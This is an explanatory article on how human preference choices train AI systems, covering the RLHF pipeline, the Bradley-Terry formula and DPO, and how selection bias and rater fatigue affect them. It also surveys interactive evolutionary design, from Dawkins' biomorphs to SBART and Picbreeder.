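# How human raters' choices train AI systems: selection bias and rater fatigue

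## How choices between outputs become a training signal

Many AI systems learn partly from people's choices. A person compares two or more outputs of a program, such as two answers to a question or four versions of an image, and picks the best one. Developers collect thousands of these picks and use them to adjust the program. They use this method when they cannot write down what makes an output good. A computer can check the answer to a sum, but no automatic check can settle which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question Lambert asks students in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models. People can often answer such a question even when they could not write a good poem themselves.

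A rater is a person who judges outputs, such as a designer, a hired annotator, a survey respondent or an ordinary user. Each judgement is a comparison, and the outputs on screen for that comparison are its option set. Interactive design programs have used raters' choices to evolve pictures. The best-known method of learning from such choices today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to language models.

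A rater's choice shows only that one rater, on one occasion, preferred one output to another. The preferred output may still be bad. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that every answer in the option set may be wrong, and the rater will still choose one. The finished system's response to a new request is extrapolated from many such choices. It can therefore go wrong through selection bias, a systematic error that arises because the options, the raters or the recorded answers do not represent those that matter.

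### From one prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full public account of the procedure. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of web text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Laboratories have changed their methods a good deal since, but this paper is still the easiest place to see how a single comparison is used in training.

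Suppose the prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Before raters can compare outputs, the developers need a model that at least attempts the task, so they fine-tune GPT-3 on answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The result is the first version of the policy, the model in training that produces the outputs. A language model generates text partly by chance, so the same prompt yields a different story each time, and the developers collect several.

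A rater then reads the stories and ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine outputs at once, because one ranking yields many comparisons. Four outputs make six pairs, and nine make thirty-six. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, since they come from the same rater and the same few outputs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training examples closely but did worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training prevented this.

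That next model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to the outputs raters chose than to the ones they rejected. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts.

In the last step, the policy answers about 31,000 further prompts, and no person looks at the answers. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce outputs that score well. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

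Raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, which was trained with this method, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons between outputs of the improved policy. Comparisons like these, made on the current policy's outputs, are called on-policy data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used outputs from earlier versions trained only on written examples, so the reward model had to score a policy whose outputs raters had seldom seen.

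### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from picks to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has score rA and output B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. For a 75% preference, the right-hand side is 0.75, so exp(-(rA - rB)) must equal 1/0.75 - 1, which is one third. The gap rA - rB is therefore the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. In general, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are three to one at 75%.

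| Share preferring A | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the developers compute the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice, and take its negative logarithm as a penalty. They then look for the scores with the lowest total penalty. Suppose 75 of 100 raters chose A and 25 chose B. If A and B have equal scores, the penalties add up to 69.3. If A's score is 2.20 higher, the total is 65.5, because each choice of B now carries a large penalty. The total is lowest, at 56.2, when the gap is 1.10. In practice few pairs get a hundred raters, so a reward model has to pool evidence from many pairs through the features their outputs share.

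Only the gap between two scores has meaning. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that their contractors' written answers averaged zero. A gap of 1.10 gives a 75% chance that A is chosen, whether three quarters of people firmly prefer A or everyone wavers and chooses A three times in four. The difference matters to a developer who wants to please a mixed public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, interpret the probability as a share of a whole population, from which each label is one random draw.

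The formula also gives each output a single score, regardless of the other outputs shown, but real preferences may not fit such scores. According to Lambert's lecture on preferences, they drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. Where the formula fits poorly, the scores also depend on pair sampling, the rule that decides which outputs are compared and how often.

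### Training the policy without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. They start from the last step of the pipeline, which maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy that solves this problem exactly multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

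The same equation, solved for the score, expresses r through the policy. Write p for the probability that the policy gives an output and q for the probability that the starting model gave it. Then

r = β log(p/q) + a term that is the same for every output to that prompt

The extra term is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only a difference of two scores, and in the difference the term cancels:

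rA - rB = β [log(pA/qA) - log(pB/qB)]

Developers can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts the raters' choices. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time. With the penalty setting β at 0.5, the policy matches that preference when its odds of A against B are nine times those of the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds must be about 59,000 times those of the starting model.

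In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer route through a reward model at controlling the sentiment of text, summarizing and simple dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages. DPO trains the policy directly on the same choices that would have trained a reward model, so any bias in them still affects the policy. Rafailov and colleagues also note that practitioners would like to reuse public comparison datasets, whose outputs may come from a different model.

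### Where selection enters

A rater's choice between outputs gives no information about how the rater would have judged outputs that weren't shown. The developer decides which models write the outputs, how many the rater sees and which are compared with each other. Options can also be too similar for a choice to mean much. Lambert's textbook reproduces a ChatGPT screen on which he was asked to choose between two answers with nearly the same content.

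The training signal also depends on who does the rating. A hotel that invites guests to leave a review hears mostly from those who were delighted or furious. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured, among other things, sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. These raters judged answers to requests that other people had written, and could misread what those people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to broader human values.

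The InstructGPT team checked whether another group of raters would have chosen differently. Contractors who had produced no training data and taken no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The team also split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, against 72.4% on the raters whose choices had gone into training. That difference is small, given that two of the training raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. These checks are good evidence that the result did not depend on a few individuals. But the new contractors came from the same suppliers as the old ones, so the checks are weak evidence about people who would never sign up for such work.

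Finally, someone decides which answers to keep. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data supplier as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Some interfaces don't let raters choose a tie, and in one early project the AI company Anthropic reduced an eight-step preference scale to a win or loss. Each of these decisions can be sensible, but they do harm when the missing answers have something in common. For instance, if raters skip ambiguous requests, the remaining data will overstate how much people agree.

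### Tired raters, and two kinds of error

A rater may judge the hundredth comparison differently from the first, but fatigue is only one possible cause. Fatigue is a change in a rater's judgements caused by sustained effort or boredom. An order effect is any change in a judgement caused by when an item appears, whether or not fatigue is the cause. For example, a decent essay looks worse straight after a brilliant one, even to a marker who has just started. Satisficing means using a shortcut to reach a good-enough answer, such as choosing the longer text, instead of weighing the options. A tired rater may satisfice, but so may a fresh one who earns the same either way. A finding that late answers differ from early ones therefore establishes an order effect, but does not by itself establish fatigue.

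Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for poor labels. Their simple model assumes that a rater either judges a comparison carefully or picks at random, but they do not measure whether tired or careless raters behave this way. They also cite reports of label noise above 20% in many preference datasets, though this figure does not separate tiredness from other causes.

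Careless answers do more damage when they err in the same direction. Random errors increasingly cancel out as the data grow, as sampling error shows. If 75% of a population prefers A and a developer asks 100 randomly chosen people, the observed share will typically miss by about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 people, it will typically miss by about 0.4, because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons.

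Suppose careful readers would split evenly between A and B, but A is longer, and raters' shared preference for length raises its share to 60%. A hundred comparisons would give 60%, give or take 5 points, and ten thousand would narrow the margin to half a point. Because raters share the preference, it doesn't average out, and the extra data only make the developer more certain of a wrong number. The reward model then scores longer outputs higher, and the policy learns to produce them.

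If raters choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, a true preference of 75% for output A over output B shows up as 70%, and the fitted gap between their scores drops from 1.10 to 0.85. Collecting more data does not correct this. A still ranks ahead of B, and if the random choices are spread evenly over the material, every preference moves towards 50% but none reverses. The distortion is worse if raters guess mainly on long or difficult outputs, because only the gaps for those outputs shrink. A rater who always clicks the left-hand output does no more harm than one who chooses at random, provided the software shuffles the sides, but shuffling does not help against a rater who always clicks the longer output.

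### Where people still make the comparisons

The distinction between the two kinds of error also matters when deciding whether people or AI should compare outputs. Developers often ask another language model to pick the better one. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between 1 and 10 dollars or more, and one AI preference less than a cent. He repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human data are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI-generated preferences are "low-noise, high-bias". The claim about AI is plausible, since a model with a quirk repeats it in every label, and he cites findings that AI judges favour their own writing. Human data are low-bias only by comparison. Lambert's textbook warns of human preferences for length, certain formatting, flattery and appealing openings, which are errors that raters share.

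In other fields, developers no longer need anyone's preference, because a program can run the tests on a piece of code or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), about a model by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes reinforcement learning on such checkable rewards, or on grades against a written rubric, as a standard stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single round of training on checkable rewards that covers tasks from mathematics and software to safety and chat.

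Developers still use human comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data both list human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, but neither gives an amount. NVIDIA's reports are more specific about how human choices are used. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that judges two answers. They trained it on HelpSteer3 (a public set of human preferences), a selection of votes by visitors to the public comparison site Arena, and artificial safety examples. They chose this design over a Bradley-Terry reward model because recent work had found that generative reward models generalise better.

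A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data mixture. For each prompt, its AI judge compares every pair of the policy's answers, reasoning about their strengths and weaknesses before scoring and ranking them. The human raters made their choices once, between other models' outputs, and the judge applies what it learned from those choices to answers no rater has read. So a model can receive nearly all its feedback from an AI and still depend on which people voted and which outputs they compared.

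People also supply comparisons in newer kinds of work where no check exists. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) covers how to repair the damage done by programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Candidate recovery plans can be ranked by a language model given a written rubric, or by a reward model trained on pairs of plans that people have compared. The claimed advantage of the human comparisons is that they reflect how much each criterion matters relative to the others, which a language model working from a rubric has to estimate.

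Chat services also sometimes ask ordinary users which of two answers is better, although Lambert notes that some companies use the results only to evaluate models. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request and train on which one the user selects. The research that Lambert reviews points towards giving the hard comparisons to paid raters and most of the rest to an AI. He reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The balance between human and AI preferences used to train their latest models is not public, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

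## One designer selecting by eye: interactive evolution

Programs that learn from a person's choice among several pictures are much older than Midjourney. In the 1980s the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote one to illustrate natural selection and described it in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program drew insect-like figures that he called biomorphs, and he bred them by picking the figure he liked best on each screen. Artists and engineers developed the idea into interactive evolution, a search method in which a person selects candidates and the program breeds variants of them.

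In interactive evolution, the rater is usually also the person who wants the result. A designer who breeds a picture for her own use doesn't have to represent a wider public, which removes one source of selection bias. The outcome still depends on which options the program shows her and how consistently she judges them.

### Display, select, breed, repeat

A biomorph is a branching line drawing. A short list of numbers, its genes, sets features such as how many branches it has and at what angles they grow. The program draws a screenful of children from one parent. According to *Revived from near extinction*, a web page about the program, each child inherits all of its parent's genes, but a random mutation may raise or lower a gene slightly. The user picks one child, which becomes the parent of the next screenful. Dawkins was surprised at how quickly he could move away from the original tree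 shape.

SBART, by the computer scientist Tatsuo Unemi, breeds abstract images in a similar way. Here the genes are a mathematical equation, which the program stores as a tree of operations such as addition, cosine and square root. For each pixel, the program puts the pixel's position into the equation and gets back three numbers, which set the hue, lightness and saturation. A session then runs as follows:

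1. The program displays 20 images.
2. The user selects the ones they prefer, which become the parents.
3. The program makes 20 new equations from those of the parents. It can mutate an equation by replacing one of its symbols, or cross two equations by swapping branches of their trees.
4. The program displays the 20 new images, and the user selects again, until one of the images is good enough.

Each screenful is both a generation and an option set. If the user picks two of 20 images, each pick beats the 18 left behind, which makes 36 comparisons.

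Researchers have used the same loop for many things besides pictures. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers, on subjects from melodies and hearing aids to robot walking. In one project, three professional tasters in Berlin guided a program that mixed five kinds of coffee bean, until they could not tell the blend from the one they were trying to match. In some of these programs, the user rates every candidate instead of selecting a few. Ratings give the search more information, but they are more tiring to produce.

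The user can only choose among forms the program can draw. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls that he had to add a gene for repeated body segments before a range of new forms could appear. When he added genes for mirror symmetry, he could immediately breed flowers and butterflies, which he could not have produced before, however carefully he selected.

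Some of the forms a program can draw turn up far more often than others. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simulations of evolving biomorphs in which moderately good forms that arose frequently could prevail over better but rarer ones. Mutation was strongly biased towards simple forms. The simulations used natural selection rather than a person's choices, but a designer selecting by eye chooses from the same uneven mix of forms.

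### A budget of 400 images

According to Takagi, two things keep the search small. A generation can have only as many candidates as fit on a screen or, for sounds and films that play one after another, as many as the user can remember. Fatigue also limits the number of generations, usually to 10 or 20 at most. With 20 images per generation, 10 to 20 generations come to 200 to 400 images.

That is very little by the standards of computer search. *System Optimization Without Numerical Target* (Takagi, 1996) points out that a program with no human judge can easily run for 1,000 or 10,000 generations. At 20 candidates per generation, that would be 20,000 to 200,000 candidates. The space to search can also be enormous. *3-D CG Lighting with an Interactive GA* (Aoki and Takagi, 1997) describes a program that sets three coloured lights in a computer-generated scene. It encodes the lighting in 114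 binary digits, which allow about 2 × 10^34 settings. It shows nine scenes at a time, so a user who lasted 20 generations would see 180 scenes.

Interactive evolution can work because the search only has to reach a region of acceptable settings, not the single best one. Any image the user can't tell apart from her ideal will do. Evolutionary search also tends to make good progress in its early generations. In one experiment Takagi describes, children bred toy robots that moved in interesting ways after five to seven generations of nine robots each.

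Evaluating even a few hundred designs by eye takes a long time. In *Improvement of Presenting Interface by Predicting the Evaluation Order*, Ohsaki and Takagi (1998) reported that people using a program that breeds cartoon faces, 20 to a generation, needed about three hours to get through 20 generations, an average of 27 seconds per face.

The limit of 10 or 20 generations is a rule of thumb about when people stop. It is weak evidence about how their judgement changes before then, and people also stop because they have what they wanted. Some people can also go past the limit. In an experiment Takagi described in 1996, three people spent 40 generations breeding filters to repair distorted speech. He had 32 listeners compare the distorted speech with the output of filters from the 10th, 20th and 40th generations, and they significantly preferred the repaired speech in all three comparisons.

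### Losing variety by chance

A designer who selects two parents from 20 images discards most of the variety on the screen, including variety in features she has never looked at. Suppose that 10 of the 20 images have a slight grain in the background, which she ignores, and that there is no mutation, so children can inherit only what their parents have.

The first parent has the grain with probability 10/20. If it does, 9 of the remaining 19 images also have it, so both parents have it with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or 90/380. The probability that neither parent has it is also 90/380. There is therefore a 180/380 chance, or about 47%, that after a single selection either every later image has the grain or none does.

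In the other 53% of cases, one parent has the grain and the other doesn't. If each child is equally likely to take after either parent, the next two parents will match half the time, so the chance that both kinds of background survive halves with every further selection.

| Selections made | Chance that both kinds of background survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

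By the tenth generation, the designer will almost certainly be looking at 20 images with the same background, though she never expressed a preference about it. If she later decides that the background matters, she will have no other background to choose. Picking more parents helps a lot. With four parents instead of two, the chance that the first selection leaves only one background falls from 47% to about 9%. With biomorphs, which always have a single parent, the chance is 100%.

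Mutation can bring a lost feature back, but slowly. Ohsaki and Takagi's face program used a mutation rate of about 3.3%. If one binary digit controlled the lost feature, at least one of the 20 new faces would regain it in roughly half of all generations. Usually only one face would, and a user who chose two parents without regard to the feature would have a one in ten chance of picking it.

SBART has a more direct remedy, which is to let the user breed separate populations in several fields (Unemi, 2003, *Simulated breeding*). A feature that dies out in one field may survive in another, and the user can carry a parent from one field to another. Unemi reports that this improves diversity and keeps the search from getting stuck. He tried it in his own graphics and music, which shows that an artist can work with it but doesn't measure how much variety it preserves.

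### Hitchhiking

In the grain example, the feature was as likely to vanish as to take over. An ignored feature is more likely to spread if it happens to occur together with one the designer wants, because the designer then selects both. This is called hitchhiking, after the similar effect in genetics.

Suppose again that there are 20 images, of which 10 are blue. The designer wants a spiral and doesn't care about colour. Only four of the images contain a spiral, and three of those are blue. She picks two of the four as parents. The chance that both are blue is 3/4 × 2/3, or one half, and if they are, every later image will be blue unless there is mutation. Blue can't disappear at this step, because only one of the spirals is another colour. On average, three-quarters of the parents she picks will be blue, compared with half of the images on the screen, so anyone who later looked through her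 selections could easily conclude that she liked blue.

How many other features are inherited along with the one the designer wanted depends on how the program produces offspring. A biomorph inherits all of its single parent's genes except the few that mutate, so the chosen figure's features are mostly passed on together. Crossing two parents can separate a spiral from its colour, but only if the program encodes them separately. In SBART, one equation produces the hue, lightness and saturation of every pixel, so pattern and colour are often hard to separate.

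These calculations follow from the breeding rules and assume that the designer ignores the feature. Real designers notice some of what is happening and can correct it, but only while some images without the unwanted feature are still on the screen.

### Judgements that waver and judgements that drift

The designer won't judge consistently, although the discussion so far has assumed she will. Takagi accepts that a person's rating of the same image or sound will fluctuate over time, and so will her idea of the goal. He argues that evolutionary search tolerates such noise, and points to simulations that used fluctuations measured in a real person. The three papers he cites for this are all from his own group.

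In *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996) had one person rate three sets of 20 cartoon faces, taken from the 1st, 10th and 20th generations of a search. They shuffled the faces and had the same person rate them again until each face had five ratings, then calculated how widely a face's ratings typically spread. Next, they ran a simulated search in which a computer generated the ratings in place of the user, and they added a random error within that spread to each rating.

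The simulations compared a fine rating scale with coarser ones of 3 to 15 levels. Over the first 20 generations, the team found little difference between them, with or without the added error. This is good evidence that a coarse scale does little harm when ratings are inconsistent, but more limited evidence that inconsistent ratings do little harm in general, because it comes from one person and one kind of picture.

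The simulated errors were also of a kind that tends to cancel out, because each was as likely to be too high as too low and none depended on the one before. Suppose a designer wants a curve of strength 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and in each of 20 generations she misses by up to 10 points in either direction, at random. The average of her 20 aims will typically be off by only 1.3 points. Now suppose she aims precisely each time, but her target rises by one point per generation, from 50 to 69. The average is then 59.5, which is 9.5 points from both her first target and her last. A search doesn't average its user's selections, but it builds on all of them, so the early ones may have eliminated the images that she would choose now.

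The experiment could not have revealed this kind of drift. Takagi and colleagues expected users to tire and their standards to become vaguer over the generations, but they reduced the repeated ratings of each face to a single measure of spread. If the person had become steadily harsher from the first round to the fifth, the spread would have widened, and the simulation would have treated the change as random noise.

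A designer's standards may change during a session. Based on participants' reports, Ohsaki and Takagi suggest that someone breeding a face may look first at the eyes, then switch to the mouth once most of the faces have similar eyes. This would be an order effect rather than fatigue, because the designer's attention shifts as her own selections change what is on the screen. A fresh person shown the same faces might look at the mouth too. In a survey, Takagi adds that users rate each image relative to the rest of its generation, so the same image can get a different rating later even if the user's taste hasn't changed.

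### Who gains from the method

Like RLHF, interactive evolution relies on results being easier to judge than to make. Aoki and Takagi's experiment with the lighting program helps test this assumption. They asked five amateur designers, with at most two years' experience, to light the figure of a woman in four ways: to look gloomy, to look cheerful, to suit a film's heroine, and to suit its villain. Each designer did this once by hand and once by rating the program's scenes on a five-point scale. Twenty judges then compared the results in pairs.

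That gave 20 cases, one for each designer and theme. In all eight cases where the judges placed the handmade lighting in the lower half of the scale, the lighting bred with the program was significantly better. In the other 12, where the handmade lighting was already good, the program mostly brought no significant improvement and sometimes made the result worse. Aoki and Takagi's explanation is that a designer who can picture the right lighting can set it up directly, while the program has to search for it. A designer who can't picture it can still tell which of nine scenes looks gloomiest.

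In his survey, Takagi writes that the lighting method helped designers with little or no experience but was not significantly useful to experienced ones. The 1997 experiment doesn't support the claim about experienced designers, since all five participants were amateurs. Aoki and Takagi warned that their result did not show the method to be useless for skilled designers. They proposed testing whether it could improve on a skilled designer's own lighting or give such a designer new ideas.

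The first half has a problem as well. The experimenters grouped the cases by how well the handmade lighting had turned out. People who do badly at one attempt tend to do better at the next, with or without help, because a bad result is partly bad luck. Four of the five designers did poorly by hand on at least one theme and well on another, so luck or the choice of theme evidently mattered. A second attempt by hand would have shown how much of the improvement was due to the program. The result still fits the idea that judging is easier than making, but the experiment is small, so it supports the idea only weakly.

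### Making selection less tiring

Takagi calls fatigue the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution. Much research has tried to reduce it, and the simplest remedy is a coarser rating scale. Deciding whether a picture deserves 62 points or 63 is much harder than giving it a mark out of five. Takagi and colleagues tested this with 18 people, who used sliders to rate cartoon faces shown one at a time. They found a five-level slider significantly easier to use than one with 196 levels. A further test with 10 people favoured a mixed method, in which users first gave rough marks, saw the faces sorted by mark, and then made fine adjustments.

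Ohsaki, Takagi and Ohya (1998) concluded that both methods significantly reduce psychological stress. Rounding the marks loses information, but in the group's simulations this noticeably slowed the search only after tens or hundreds of generations. Nearly every user would have stopped by then.

In the 1996 tests, however, participants used each version for only three generations before saying how easy it was to enter a rating. Ease of use may well delay fatigue, but three generations are too few to show whether people with the coarser scale can go on for longer, or whether their fifteenth selection is as careful as their first.

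Attempts to improve the display have had mixed results. Ohsaki and Takagi used the previous generation's ratings to predict how the user would rate the next faces, and sorted them in that order. In simulation, the predicted order was significantly closer to the right one than the usual unsorted display was. With 16 real users it was no closer, and they found the sorted display no easier to use. The prediction treated all parts of a face alike, while many participants said they gave some parts more weight. The experimenters also stopped after five generations to avoid tiring the participants, which left little fatigue for the sorted display to reduce.

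Sounds are harder to judge than pictures because the user has to compare what she is hearing with what she remembers. Takagi reports that marking the best sound so far and letting the user replay it at any time helped significantly. For films, some researchers showed two at a time and ran a knockout tournament. A knockout among 20 films takes 19 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. Each comparison is also less tiring than giving a single film a mark. But a knockout ranks the films below the winner unreliably, since a good film may lose to the best one in the first round.

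Other researchers let the user intervene in the search. Takagi and Kishi (1999) built a program for composing a likeness of a face, in which the user could lock a feature that was already right, such as the eyes, while the program varied the rest. According to Takagi's survey, each step took 30% longer with locking, but users still finished sooner, and the final face was significantly closer to the target. Unemi's partial breeding in SBART is similar. Locking deliberately gives up variety in one feature while the user selects for the others.

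Another intervention replaces some of the judging with a flat map that shows the candidates as points. In *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion*, Boschetti and Takagi let the user indicate on such a map where the best solution might lie. Takagi reports that on standard mathematical test problems, a search with 20 candidates and a map did as well as an ordinary search with 100 to 1,000 candidates. This is a large gain, but it may not carry over to design, because a designer's taste, unlike a mathematical problem, may not have a fixed right answer.

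Locking features has the best support of these remedies, because the test measured both time taken and the quality of the result. Researchers have also tried training models to predict the user's ratings and sharing the selection among many users, but fatigue remains a problem. Takagi (2018), in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, lists much the same remedies as he had 17 years earlier, gives no figures for how well they work, and still describes fatigue as a serious obstacle to practical use. Pei and Takagi (2024), in *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation*, write that most papers in the field describe applications and that almost all the others aim to reduce user fatigue.

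## Picbreeder: many people selecting in turn

Most users of interactive evolution stop after 10 or 20 generations, often before anything recognisable has appeared. Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida opened in August 2007, let each user continue from where another had stopped. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe how the site worked and how people used it in its first three years.

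### Breeding, publishing and branching

Picbreeder draws images much as SBART does, by turning each pixel's position into a colour, but it uses a small neural network instead of an equation. The network combines simple functions, and it also takes the pixel's distance from the centre as an input. A bell curve can make a pattern symmetrical because it has the same height at equal distances on either side of its peak. A sine wave makes a pattern repeat. The first networks are tiny, but an algorithm called NEAT occasionally adds a function or connection as they breed, so later images can be more detailed.

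Selection works as in SBART, but with 15 images per generation. When a user likes an image enough, she publishes it. Any visitor can then branch it, which means breeding from a copy of its network and leaving the published image unchanged. One user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from a random start. A branch from an existing landscape produced a different one in 14 generations, because it inherited the shoreline and skyline.

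Users who want different things from the same image can each start their own branch from it. Some earlier shared projects had asked people to vote instead. In the Living Image Project, everyone voted on a single population of images, and the project had completed only 25 generations after 14 months and 8,346 votes.

A branch inherits any hitchhiking features of its starting image, but Picbreeder keeps every published image, so users can go back to an earlier one that lacks those features.

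### How widely the work was spread

By August 2010, users had made more than 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 images, 827 of them the researchers' own. Secretan and colleagues give these averages:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Generations in the session that produced an image | 20.3 | 11 |
| Generations in the image's whole ancestry | 151.2 | 135 |
| Earlier sessions in its ancestry | 9.8 | 7 |

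The typical session was well within what one person can manage, but the typical image had more than ten times as many generations behind it as a single session. Branching clearly let searches run past the limit on their length.

It is less clear whether the longer searches led to better images. Secretan and colleagues point out that only 2% of the 763 images in the site's top-rated category had an ancestry of 20 generations or fewer, but most images on the site had long ancestries. Even without that 2%, the top-rated images averaged 153.9 generations, hardly more than the 151.2 for the whole site. The correlation between an image's number of generations and its average rating was only 0.088.

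The figures also count sessions, not people. Since 88% of images were branches, the average image had 0.88 branches, but only 0.27 users branched it on average. Anonymous users, who published 15.5% of the images, can't account for the whole gap. Either users often branched the same image several times, or the count of users excludes people who branched their own images. An image with ten sessions behind it may therefore reflect the choices of far fewer than ten people.

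One Picbreeder user published over 2,500 images, about a third of the total, and the ten most prolific users published over half of the top-rated ones. The average of 26.5 images per user implies that only about 240 of the roughly 500 registered users published anything, and most visitors only looked. The archive therefore records what some keen hobbyists liked, which is a form of selection bias even though nobody screened the participants.

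Picbreeder is also a poor record of fatigue, because its statistics leave out sessions that people abandoned. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later and larger set of 9,758 published images and found that 71% of sessions lasted 20 generations or fewer, but one lasted 765. Users could save their work and come back to it, so even that session may have been spread over several sittings.

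### Which images visitors saw

Picbreeder's front page showed published images in several groups. One group held top-rated images, which needed at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Another held the images that users had branched most often, and a third held recent images with good ratings. To give less popular work a chance, the page also showed eight random images each time it loaded. Visitors could also search by tag or browse an image's ancestors and descendants.

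Under these rules, popular images could become more popular. People can only rate an image they have seen, and an image with many branches moves up the most-branched list, where more people see it and may branch it too.

Secretan and colleagues report that an average of 1.09 users branched each top-rated image, four times the average for all images. The top-rated images made up about 10% of the archive, so they received roughly 41% of the branching, if each user counts once per image. Visibility need not be the cause of this strong concentration. Users both rate and branch good images, and they have had more time to do so with old ones. A user who branches an image may also be more likely to rate it.

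A better test would compare images just above the 3.0 cut-off with images just below it, which should be about equally good but were not equally visible. Secretan and colleagues don't report such a comparison. About 12% of the images began from scratch, which makes roughly 900 family trees, but the paper doesn't say how many descendants each one had. Only about 280 of the 763 top-rated images had parents on the top-rated list, so an image could become top-rated without one. The data are compatible with visibility steering later selection towards a few lineages, but they don't establish it.

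### Breeding the same images again

People who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture, such as a butterfly, were often frustrated. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer would do better. They set each of six images that users had bred as a target for the same NEAT software. A program replaced the user and favoured the images that most resembled the target.

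The program compared the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, with the target's. Where an image had the value c and the target had t, the difference was

d = 1 - exp(-5|c - t|)

The image's score was 1 minus the square of the average d, so a perfect match scored 1. A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average error of 5.75%, but that figure is right only if the average d isn't squared. When it is squared, a score of 0.75 means an average d of 0.5, which is an error of about 14% if the error is the same everywhere. Unless the paper's formula is a misprint, the criterion was looser than they thought, which makes the failures more striking.

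Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation.

| Target | Successful runs | Median generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in new networks (average) | Connections in original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 965 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 2,320 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
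| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The line of images that led to the skull took 74 generations of 15 images each, or about 1,100 images. A full automatic run went through 4.5 million images without producing anything close to the skull.

Woolley and Stanley conclude that the fixed objective caused the failure. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept these images because they liked them, whereas a program that rewards resemblance to a skull discards them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would only make this worse. They also think that even the successful runs built needlessly large networks, because the program matched the target patch by patch.

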